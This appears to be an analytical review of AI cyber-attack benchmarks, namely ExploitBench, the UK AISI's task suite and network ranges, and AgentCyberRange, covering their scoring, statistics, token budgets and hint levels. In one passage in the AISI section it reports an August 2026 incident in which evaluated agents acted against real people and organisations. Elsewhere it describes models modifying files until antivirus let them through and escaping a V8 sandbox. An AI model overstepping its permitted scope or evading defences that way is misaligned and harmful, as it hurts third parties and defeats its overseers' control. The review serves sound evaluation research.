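Lee and Brumley think the public models were limited by ability rather than by the number of turns, because many of their runs stalled well short of the turn limit. That is plausible for most of them, but GPT-5.5 improved with coaching, which suggests that it had sometimes stopped too soon. The limit may also have held back Mythos Preview. When it escaped the sandbox, it did so after 206 turns on average, which left less than a third of the turns for the final tier.

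The two accounts disagree about who carried out the tests. The paper says that Anthropic supplied credits for using its models but had no part in the measurements. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. If Cheng and colleagues are right, the model's developer produced the main result and outsiders checked it.

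### A perfect score by September

On 1 September 2026, three and a half months after the date on the ExploitBench paper, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on the benchmark. Government testers have also run ExploitBench on the Chinese model Kimi K3.

According to Epoch AI, ExploitBench's main leaderboard score is the average share of flags a model earns across its runs, so it is not the share of flaws the model fully exploited. If all 16 flags apply to every flaw, a model could earn the nine flags in Tiers 3 to 5 each time and score 56% without ever escaping the sandbox. The average can therefore hide where a model stops, which the ladder was meant to show.

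OpenAI's score is more lenient than the leaderboard's average. According to Socket, OpenAI's score combines the flags from five attempts at each flaw, so Astra could have scored 100% while failing most of its attempts. OpenAI also ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products.

Scores for other models are also hard to compare across sources. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* repeats OpenAI's comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70%. But LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, had listed the older Claude Fable 5 at 78% in June. Fable 5.1 may really be worse than Fable 5 at this task, but different test settings are at least as likely an explanation.

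OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen the old flaws during training, so it built an internal set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On these, noze reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop is consistent with Astra having seen the old flaws, but does not prove it. The newer flaws may be harder, and the scoring may differ, since OpenAI describes these results as rates of code execution. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during the test and used them in an exploit, so even these results do not measure only its ability to exploit the assigned flaws.

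### What other benchmarks count as success

Other exploit benchmarks set the bar in different places.

| Benchmark | Targets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects | An input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one |
| BountyBench | 40 flaws in 25 real systems | Separate passes for detecting, exploiting and patching a flaw |
| CVE-Bench | Critical flaws in web applications | A harmful effect, such as taking data from the application |
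| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Running code without permission, through the intended flaw |
| KEX-bench | 45 tasks on the Linux and Windows kernels | One named ability, such as writing a set value to a set place in memory |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8 | No single pass mark: up to 16 flags per flaw |

Lee and Brumley are right that CyberGym's grading stops once the program crashes. Chen and colleagues add that this rule mostly limits the benchmark to memory errors in C and C++ programs.

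The criticism of BountyBench is weaker. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Each task is pass or fail, but the separate tasks for exploiting and patching still show where a model is weak. OpenAI's Codex, for instance, patched 90% of the flaws but exploited only 32.5%. BountyBench also grades difficulty by varying how much the model is told, from nothing about the flaw to its details. Lee and Brumley themselves say that exploiting a web application is essentially a single step, so there would be few stages to grade.

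ExploitBench describes CVE-Bench inconsistently. In one place it says CVE-Bench detects success with tools that look for memory errors in compiled programs. Elsewhere it describes CVE-Bench as a benchmark of web applications in which success means causing a harmful effect, such as copying a database. The second way of measuring success makes more sense for web applications.

They also criticise tests that switch off standard defences, as ExploitGym does by default. That criticism is fair for ExploitGym's main scores, but *ExploitGym* (2026) also tested models with the defences on and found that they still succeeded, though substantially less often. Its wider range of targets also leaves more room to measure improvement. In OpenAI's comparison, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 42.4% on ExploitGym.

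KEX-bench is the best independent support for the idea of a ladder. It tests the kernel, the core of an operating system, and its oracles do not count a crash as success. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that models often triggered a flaw but could not use it to gain the required ability. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 15 of the 45 tasks, and 31 when it was also given an example that triggered the flaw. Finding the trigger was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but 14 tasks remained unsolved even with the example.

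Jang and colleagues also show that the result of a single run can be misleading. They ran GPT-5.4 five more times on the 25 Linux tasks, with the example provided. It solved between 8 and 13 tasks in each run, but it solved 21 of the tasks at least once.

### One target, with the patch supplied

ExploitBench covers only V8, and testing another browser engine would require new oracles for the top tier. Public models made most of their progress on flaws in WebAssembly, so a different selection of V8 flaws could have changed their scores considerably. Mythos Preview's results depended less on the type of flaw. Its 18 successes were on six WebAssembly flaws, three from the compiler family and nine from an older group.

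Success at the top tier also gives an attacker far less than control of a computer. Cheng and colleagues say that in a browser it would be like controlling one tab. Lee and Brumley did not test whether an exploit would work against an unknown version of V8, avoid detection or keep the attacker's access. They warn against reading their scores as the success rate of real attacks.

Supplying the patch makes the task easier, since the model does not have to find the flaw and many patches come with a test that triggers it. The set-up is still realistic, because attackers can read published patches before every user has installed the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI (2026) reports that GLM 5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight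 model, so anyone can download it. Its predecessor, GLM 5.1, never escaped the V8 sandbox in the May tests. Firefox is a different target, so comparing the two results does not show how much the models improved, but it does show that the May figures are a poor guide to what public models can do now.

Memorization is the hardest limitation to assess. Many of these flaws have published explanations, which models may have read in training. ExploitBench instructs models to ignore anything they think they know about a flaw, but this offers little protection. The random challenges protect better against copying. Lee and Brumley audited 615 of the 1,107 bare-model runs and found 429 submissions with fixed memory addresses, a sign of a copied or guessed answer. None earned credit for those addresses. But a model could still remember a published method and rebuild the exploit from it. Lee and Brumley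 saw models draw on general techniques in this way, much as human experts do, and they do not claim to have ruled out more specific recall.

At least one of Mythos Preview's exploits is hard to explain as recall. The publicly known exploits for CVE-2023-6702 worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the same technique with the original exploit's author, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues report that he knew of no public information about it. Astra's use of a remembered flaw, however, is evidence of recall, so the scores probably reflect both skill and memory. Testing on newly disclosed flaws is the best way to separate the two, but OpenAI's set is internal, and any public set will become familiar to later models.

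## The UK institute's task suite and first two ranges

AISI tests models on a suite of short, self-contained tasks, which it uses to estimate how fast they are improving, and on simulated networks, where a model has to carry an attack from one machine to the next. The networks test a different kind of work from ExploitBench, which gives a model one flaw and the patch that fixed it. An intruder in a company network starts with neither, and first has to find out which of many machines matter and which weaknesses would help the attack progress.

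### Why AISI built its own ranges

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute moved from puzzles to networks. AISI often has only a short time with a model before its release, so it committed early to tests that a program can grade. It commissioned its own CTFs because it thought it knew the relevant risks better than the organisers of hacking contests, and later adapted public ones. Solutions to public CTFs are often online, but these contests already have records of how long people took to solve the challenges.

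A hidden string makes a CTF easy to grade, but it shows only whether the model finished. AISI also analysed the logs, partly with automatic graders, to learn how far failed attempts got. Sometimes its staff worked through a hard task with a model to see how much help the model needed.

Ghanem's larger complaint was that CTFs do not resemble the networks people worry about.

| Feature | Typical CTF | What Ghanem wanted in a range |
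|---|---|---|
| Network | A few containers that can all see one another | Machines separated by firewalls |
| Operating systems | Almost always Linux | Several, including Windows |
| Search | Few false leads and little to explore | False leads, and exploration that matters |
| Information | Confined to one puzzle | A coherent story, with clues on one machine about others |
| Monitoring | Rarely any | Realistic defensive tools that show whether the model raises alarms |
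| Success | A recovered string | A measured effect, such as a change to simulated industrial equipment |

A designer could add most of these features to a CTF one at a time, but AISI mostly chose to build from scratch. One missing feature was dull work, such as mapping a large network and following leads that go nowhere, which CTFs mostly leave out because it would bore players. Ghanem thinks comparing models with people is probably most useful on this kind of work.

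Giving a range a coherent story takes a lot of work. Some tools generate ranges automatically by combining stock weaknesses in different ways, which gives many possible routes. But a document on one machine that reveals something about the design of another only makes sense if someone planned both. Experts therefore have to design such a range as a whole, which may be one reason AISI still had only two in May 2026.

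AISI looked for an existing range but found none that quite suited its needs. Some dated from the early 2020s and tested older kinds of AI or fixed attack programs. Others were designed to train people and often limited what players could do so that each exercise taught them about one weakness. Ghanem also suspects that few good ranges exist because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, which he considers "probably a good thing".

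AISI runs its ranges as full virtual machines on its own servers, whereas most CTFs use lightweight containers. Virtual machines can run Windows, and AISI can control how they connect to one another. Ghanem said this also made it fairly safe to install software with known flaws. However, AISI's testing has not always stayed contained. In an August 2026 incident, AISI found that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organisations.

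The first published range results appeared in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 and covered three of the nine flags in one range. Models increasingly captured the easiest of the three but rarely the other two. These results still did not meet two of Ghanem's aims. AISI scored progress by recovered strings and reported results for each flag in isolation, so the figures did not show whether a model could complete the whole chain.

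### The narrow suite

AISI's self-contained tasks, which it calls its narrow suite, cover finding and exploiting flaws, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. The full suite has 96 tasks. For comparisons with older models AISI uses 70 of them, whose make-up it gives in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026):

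| Level | Human experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. No model had solved an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

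Success rates at four levels are hard to turn into a trend, because a model that has mastered one level can improve only on the next. AISI therefore also calculates time horizons. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need and fits a curve that relates this time to a model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the time at which that chance is 80%. Experts made timed attempts at over a third of the tasks. For the rest, AISI uses experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low.

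With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), this means that in AISI's set-up, and with that token budget, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the tasks in the suite. The model itself may take more or less time than the experts. Its chance of success falls below 80% on longer tasks, but it can still complete some of them.

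Horizons are still easier to explain than most benchmark scores. *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), a separate project, defends them for that reason. A policymaker can understand that a model completes six-minute tasks half the time, and can then ask when models will complete tasks that take an hour or a day.

### What a doubling time implies

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 its estimate had been eight months. If growth is exponential, a horizon of H₀ minutes becomes, after t months with a doubling time of d months:

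H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

A 16-minute horizon grows to about 94 minutes after a year if it doubles every 4.7 months, but only to about 45 minutes if it doubles every eight months, the earlier estimate. After two years, the horizons are about nine hours and two hours, so the choice of doubling time matters more in longer projections.

The two estimates may differ partly because AISI counted different models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave an upper bound of eight months for a trend starting in early 2023. The newer estimate uses data from late 2024 onward, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

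AISI describes its exponential curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The curve is fitted to a small number of models, but the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. At those rates, the 16-minute horizon would grow to between 84 and 122 minutes in a year. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation assumes that the human times are right and that growth continues at the same rate.

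Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both of AISI's trends in spring 2026, and in May the institute could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures horizons for software engineering, provide some independent support for rapid growth. AISI calculates from them that software engineering horizons doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024, or every 4.0 months if Mythos Preview is included. But METR also uses human time to measure difficulty, so its method has the same weakness.

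The suite has too few long tasks for the newest models. Only six take a human eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI timed only a few people on those six. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap. The upper error bars for both models are very large because a curve cannot show where a model begins to fail if it doesn't fail at the longest tasks.

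Oddly, then, AISI later estimated the horizon for frontier models at only about two hours under the same cap. Failures on shorter tasks may have lowered the estimate. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks people finish quickly and easily complete others that people find hard, so the time a person needs is only a rough guide to whether a model can complete a task.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

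The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, has about 20 machines in four separate parts. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete it, longer than for any task in the narrow suite.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. In *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Help Net Security describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Cooling Tower proved harder than The Last Ones despite having fewer than a quarter as many steps, which suggests that steps in the two ranges don't represent equal amounts of work.

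Steps within a range probably differ in difficulty too. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, averaged 22 steps in April 2026, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Opus had not necessarily done half of the work, because the remaining steps could be much harder or easier than the first 16. AISI marks important milestones on its charts, which are a better guide to what an attacker would have gained.

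Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower in April. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the office-computer part of the range and its ability on the rest remained untested.

In May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint, or later version, of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Because two versions of Mythos Preview produced different results within about a month, a model's name alone does not identify what AISI tested.

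In a joint assessment with AISI in July, CAISI (2026) found that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it once in ten. Moonshot had announced that it would release the model's weights that month, which would let anyone download a model capable of an attack that only a restricted model had completed in April.

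Kimi K3 was much less consistent than the leading American models. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best of them and 11 for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in June. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from this progress whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or could no longer sustain a long plan. A better scaffold might fix poor planning but would help less with a missing skill.

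AISI judged that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the closed frontier on the narrow tasks and nearly seven months behind on the ranges. It considers the range figure weaker evidence because it comes from far fewer tests. For the same reason, it does not use ranges to estimate time horizons.

### How little ten runs settle

One success shows that a model can complete an attack, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often it will. The textbook confidence interval is the observed success rate plus or minus a margin of error. It relies on the central limit theorem, so it works badly with few runs. If a model fails all ten, the margin is zero, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed.

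*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes a better method for small samples, the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate p in n runs, the interval is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The formula shifts the middle of the interval from the observed rate towards 50%, and shifts it further when there are fewer runs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail results, after comparing several methods on artificial data and on real AI evaluations. Applied to The Last Ones, it gives these ranges:

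| Model | Completed runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Mythos Preview (April) and GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Best closed model by July | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

(The exact binomial method, which is more cautious, gives the wider range of 7–65% for three successes in ten.)

The later checkpoint completed the range twice as often as the earlier one, but the intervals overlap by almost 30 percentage points. If both checkpoints really succeeded 45% of the time, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The results on The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence that the later checkpoint was better. The improvement is more believable because the later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower three times, while the earlier one never completed it.

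By the same reasoning, GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview may not be equally good, even though each succeeded in three of ten runs. One could have a true success rate of 15% and the other 55%. The average number of steps completed is a better basis for comparison because it also counts progress in failed runs. AISI's charts also show the lowest and highest results among the runs at each token budget.

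Narrowing the interval to ten points either side of a success rate near 50% would take about a hundred runs. AISI paid about $85 for a full run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so a hundred runs would cost roughly $8,500 for one model on one range. Stronger models may cost more, but money is probably not the main obstacle for a government institute. Time may be the main obstacle, because AISI often has only brief access to a model before its release. AISI has since published a tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

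More runs would reduce only the uncertainty from chance. They would not show whether The Last Ones resembles other company networks, and with two ranges AISI had little evidence about that.

### What the token budget changes

AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for a run on a range, 40 times the cap it uses for its published time horizons. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so under the smaller cap Mythos Preview would have appeared unable to take over the network. It was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects a larger budget would have improved its results further.

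On the narrow suite, success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a little more than four and a half doublings, so each one would add about five points. Each doubling also takes more tokens than the one before, from two million extra for the first to around 25 million for the last.

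Longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task with the time a person needs for it, and found that tokens rise with time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so a low horizon may reflect the cap rather than the limit of the model's ability.

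The token cap also affects how fast progress appears, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the year before AISI's mid-2026 analysis, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month doubling time shortened in proportion, it would be about three months. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

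How much a model can do with a given token budget also depends on its scaffold. In one experiment for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold of a leading model. Success on a set of development tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, and the improved scaffold needed about 13% of the tokens to reach the same 25% success rate as an unoptimised one.

Irregular has proposed combining budget and reliability in one measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. A model that completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, at $85 a run, would cost about $283 per takeover, or $14 for each hour the expert was estimated to need. With only ten runs, the Wilson interval for the success rate gives a range of about $140 to $790 per takeover.

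Cost per success first falls as the token budget grows, because very small budgets produce hardly any successes. It later rises because the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. AISI suggests that testers look for the budget with the lowest cost per success. That budget is suitable for estimating what an attacker would sensibly spend, but it can miss the hardest tasks a model can do, which a well-funded attacker might pay for.

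At advertised prices, 100 million tokens on a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. But DeepSeek's model performed worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was itself behind the frontier, and a low price per run does not make an attack cheap if no run succeeds.

### Access, alarms and the planted path

AISI deliberately gives the model initial access. When an audience member asked about tricking staff into revealing their passwords, Ghanem replied that there are many ways to get into a network and that AISI wanted to know what a model can do afterwards. AISI had also scaled back its studies of deceptive emails because it thought others had already shown that risk well enough. The ranges also have no simulated employees for the model to deceive later in the attack. Attackers must get in before they can use the skills the ranges measure,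 so the 20-hour estimate covers only part of a real intrusion.

The lack of defenders is a bigger gap by AISI's own standards. Ghanem said that a model's ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing he would want to check, and realistic monitoring was one of his reasons for building ranges. But these two ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model can search noisily, and its score does not show whether it could have worked more quietly. In a monitored network, a model told to be careful might do better than its logs suggest, or it might lose the speed that let it finish.

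The ranges also contain a planted path, a route to compromise that the builders deliberately included. Without one, testers could not be sure that a failed model had missed anything, and they could not count 32 steps in a fixed order. But it also guarantees that an attack is possible, which is not true of every real network. AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted path. Two OpenAI models had solved it by December 2026, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

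## AgentCyberRange: an open benchmark of simulated company networks

AISI does not release The Last Ones, so outside researchers cannot rerun it to check the scores. In June 2026, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai published *AgentCyberRange*, a benchmark that other researchers can run. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) call it the first open collection of several ranges for testing how well AI systems attack on their own.

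The benchmark has two separately scored tracks. One contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications, and the other contains eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, most of them decoys. The team tested six systems, each a model paired with a scaffold. The best was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex, which solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks without hints.

### Flaws in web applications

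The web track uses real software, such as WordPress, the online-shop program PrestaShop and the AI tool ComfyUI. Of the 110 flaws, 56 are already public and 18 are zero-days, which nobody had disclosed before the Fudan team reported them to the developers. The team created the other 36 by altering the software. For example, it removed a safety check from a WordPress function that a visitor can reach only from the site's administration area.

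The artificial flaws give some protection against memorization, because they exist only in the benchmark and remembered exploits are of little use against them. But they make up a third of the web score, and their realism depends on how well the benchmark's six security experts imitated programmers' mistakes.

The model gets a web address but no source code, and has to find as many flaws as it can. Some vulnerable pages appear only after the model has logged in or placed an order. ExploitBench, by contrast, supplies both the source code and the patch.

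### Eight networks, mostly decoys

A network task begins at one or more machines that the model can reach from outside. Liu and colleagues call these tasks the post-exploitation track, but the model still has to break into the first machine, whereas AISI's ranges provide initial access. The model then works inwards through separate networks, and to reach each new network it has to take over one of the few machines that connect to it.

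| Range | Machines | On the attack chain | Decoys | Networks | Requires evading defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 7 | No |
| 2 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 23 | 6 | 17 | 6 | No |
| 4 | 22 | 6 | 16 | 6 | No |
| 5 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| 7 | 18 | 3 | 15 | 4 | No |
| 8 | 19 | 6 | 13 | 4 | Yes |
| Total | 156 | 43 | 113 | 39 | 4 of 8 |

(The network counts may be approximate. The paper's table gives seven for range 1, but its sample instructions for the same range mention five.)

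The decoys provide the false leads that Ghanem said CTFs lack. In the failed runs that Liu and colleagues examined, models spent many steps on machines with nothing to exploit. An experienced tester would first work out which machines were likely to be exploitable.

In Range 6, for example, the chain runs from a blog server to a company wiki, where the model can recover a login for the company's code repository. The code there reveals a weakness in another machine. In the version the paper analyses, models took over the wiki but did not search it properly, so they never found the rest of the chain. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for security testing, also failed.

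Some machines restart during a task, and a model loses its access unless it has arranged a way back in. Liu and colleagues list this skill, called persistence, for range 5 only. A later benchmark, *CyberPersistBench* (2026), tests persistence separately with 203 core tasks. Its results suggest that agents struggle to keep access reliably.

Some ranges also have a simulated defender, a software agent that watches for signs of an attack, such as repeated failed logins, and reacts to them. Others have antivirus software or honeypots, which are fake services meant to catch intruders. GPT-5.5 and the other models could often modify a blocked file until the antivirus software let it through, but they repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs.

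Liu and colleagues conclude that stealth is still a challenge for these systems. But the sample instructions for the network track tell the model to "iterate aggressively" and keep moving to new machines, so the noise is only weak evidence that the models could not have worked quietly. The overall score also combines defended and undefended ranges, so it does not show how much the defenders helped. In the direct comparison by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, AI defenders cut the attackers' success from 41–100% to 0–55%.

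The ranges run in containers rather than virtual machines, and the Fudan team ran every experiment on one server with 32 processor cores, so a university laboratory could afford to repeat the tests. The benchmark does not cover attacks on Windows domains (the central login systems of many companies), cloud accounts or employees.

### Markers and a common runner

To prove it has taken over a machine, the model writes a file with a set name to a set folder on that machine. If the task requires full control, the folder is one that only an administrator can write to. The benchmark automatically checks each machine for the file at regular intervals and counts the machines that have it.

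A marker is harder to obtain by a shortcut than a flag because the model has to create it and can't just find it or remember it from training, as Milner and colleagues saw models do with flags. A model could still remember a published route to the machine, and a marker proves only that the model had access at one moment.

On the web track, the checker first looks for a harmful effect, such as the model reading a random value from the application's database. It then compares the web address with the one in the benchmark's reference solution, because one application may have several flaws of the same type. This makes the scores more precise, but a real flaw that is not in the reference solutions does not count. For example, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI that let an attacker write files where they did not belong, and its main score did not include this.

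The team's software, CAGE, runs each system in its own container with the same instructions and tools, resets the targets between runs and records every exchange with the model. It also records why each run ended, so researchers can distinguish a model's failures from crashes and lost connections. Web tasks allow 150 steps and network tasks allow 500, and each task has a two-hour time limit.

### One model, several headline figures

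Each system attempted every task three times. The table gives the results without hints. "Best of three" counts a target as solved if at least one run succeeded.

| Model and scaffold | Web, average | Web, best of three | Network, average | Network, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
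| Qwen 3.7 Max, Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, Claude Code | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi K2.6, Kimi Code | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The paper's labels are easy to misread. It calls the average "Pass@3 (Avg.)", but only its "Pass@3 (Max)" is pass@3 in the usual sense.

The network percentages also leave out some of the 156 machines, apparently the decoys. The best-of-three figures all correspond to whole numbers out of 41, which is close to the 43 machines on the attack chains. If the decoys are excluded, GPT-5.5 took over about 13 machines in an average run, rather than the 49 that a share of all 156 would imply.

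For GPT-5.5 on the same eight networks, the paper supports four different headlines:

| | Average | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 31.7% (13 of 41) | 43.9% (18 of 41) |
| Most detailed hints | 46.3% (19 of 41) | 68.3% (28 of 41) |

All four figures are accurate, though the highest is more than twice the lowest. The best-of-three figures count every machine taken in at least one of the three runs, so the model may not have reached 18 in any single run. An attacker who kept returning to the same network might accumulate machines in the same way.

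GPT-5.5's best-of-three score was 43.9%, much lower than the 68% that the formula 1 − (1 − p)³ would predict if the model had an independent 31.7% chance of taking each machine in every run. The model must therefore have taken many of the same machines each time and repeatedly missed others. This is expected in a chained attack, because a failure near the start puts every later machine out of reach. Because the targets are linked in this way, 41 of them provide less evidence than 41 separate tasks would.

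The web results varied more from run to run. GPT-5.5 found 31 different flaws over three runs, 17 of them at least twice and, judging by the totals, only five in all three runs. Kimi K2.6 made only ten finds in total, covering nine different flaws.

GPT-5.5 has a large lead on the networks and ranks first on every measure, but the order of the other systems is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.7 is second on average, yet in the paper's single-run column Qwen 3.7 Max is second and Opus ties for fourth. The averages of the four systems from Opus to GLM-5.1 differ by less than two machines per run. In *CyberPersistBench*, the relative strengths of the agents changed with the layout of the network, which is another reason for caution.

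GPT-5.5's score of 31.7% measures something different from its similar 30% on The Last Ones. AISI counted complete takeovers, whereas Liu and colleagues counted individual machines. In range 1, the case they describe in most detail, GPT-5.5 got through several networks without completing the final attack path.

### What the hints reveal

The benchmark repeats every task at three hint levels. On the web track, Level 0 gives only the application's address, Level 1 also identifies the vulnerable pages, and Level 2 adds the type of each flaw. On the network track, Level 0 gives only the entry points, Level 1 adds a map of the networks, and Level 2 adds specific weaknesses, such as a flaw's CVE identifier or the location of a leaked password. The scores below are averages over three runs.

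| Model | Web 0 | Web 1 | Web 2 | Network 0 | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 20.6% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
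| Kimi K2.6 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

On the web track, telling the models where the flaws were helped every model and doubled GPT-5.5's score. Liu and colleagues infer that finding the vulnerable page is a major bottleneck. A separate analysis supports this inference, as GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. However, part of the gain may come from the 150-step limit, because a model that knows where to look can spend all its steps on exploitation.

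Finding the page is not the only difficulty. Even with the location and type of every flaw, GPT-5.5 failed on two-thirds of them.

A map barely helped on the networks, and three models scored slightly lower with one, though the drops are small enough to be chance. Telling the models about specific weaknesses helped all six, and Opus 4.7 improved most relative to its score with the map alone, from 10.6% to 30.1%. The models seem to have more trouble working out what to attack on each machine than learning which machines exist. In a real intrusion, an attacker with inside information or a good vulnerability scanner might start closer to Level 2 than to Level 0.

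Hints do not cleanly isolate a model's weakness. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a useful hint with an equally long message without useful guidance, a control that AgentCyberRange's levels lack. The task tested whether a model could reuse information it had seen earlier, but in many runs Gemini 2.5 Flash failed before seeing that information. The useful hint increased the share of runs in which the model saw it from 65.5% to 95.4%, but lowered that share for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. The gaps between AgentCyberRange's levels may therefore be a poor guide to where later models get stuck.

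### Scaffolds, refusals and the clock

CAGE gives every system the same task instructions, but the scaffolds differ. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Qwen and Kimi ran in their own developers' software, while DeepSeek and GLM ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. The comparison is realistic, since people often use a model with its developer's tools, but it cannot separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. For instance, only GPT-5.5 visibly used specialised tools for finding hidden pages, which could be due to the model or to its scaffold, Codex.

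The Fudan team has its own evidence that a scaffold can raise a model's score. Its Whitzard agent scored 91.2% on CyberGym with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 14.5% above DeepSeek's own result, according to the China Science Daily article *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二* (江, 2026). A scaffold tuned for security work might also raise DeepSeek V4-Pro's score on AgentCyberRange, although PentestGPT-V2's failure on the wiki chain suggests that specialised software does not solve every problem.

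*Science of Frontier AI Risk Evaluation and Discovery*, the research agenda of Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, the lab behind the benchmark, recommends reporting the model, scaffold, environment, task and budget together. The AgentCyberRange paper largely does so, and includes the version number of each scaffold. A headline that credits 31.7% to "GPT-5.5" omits most of this information.

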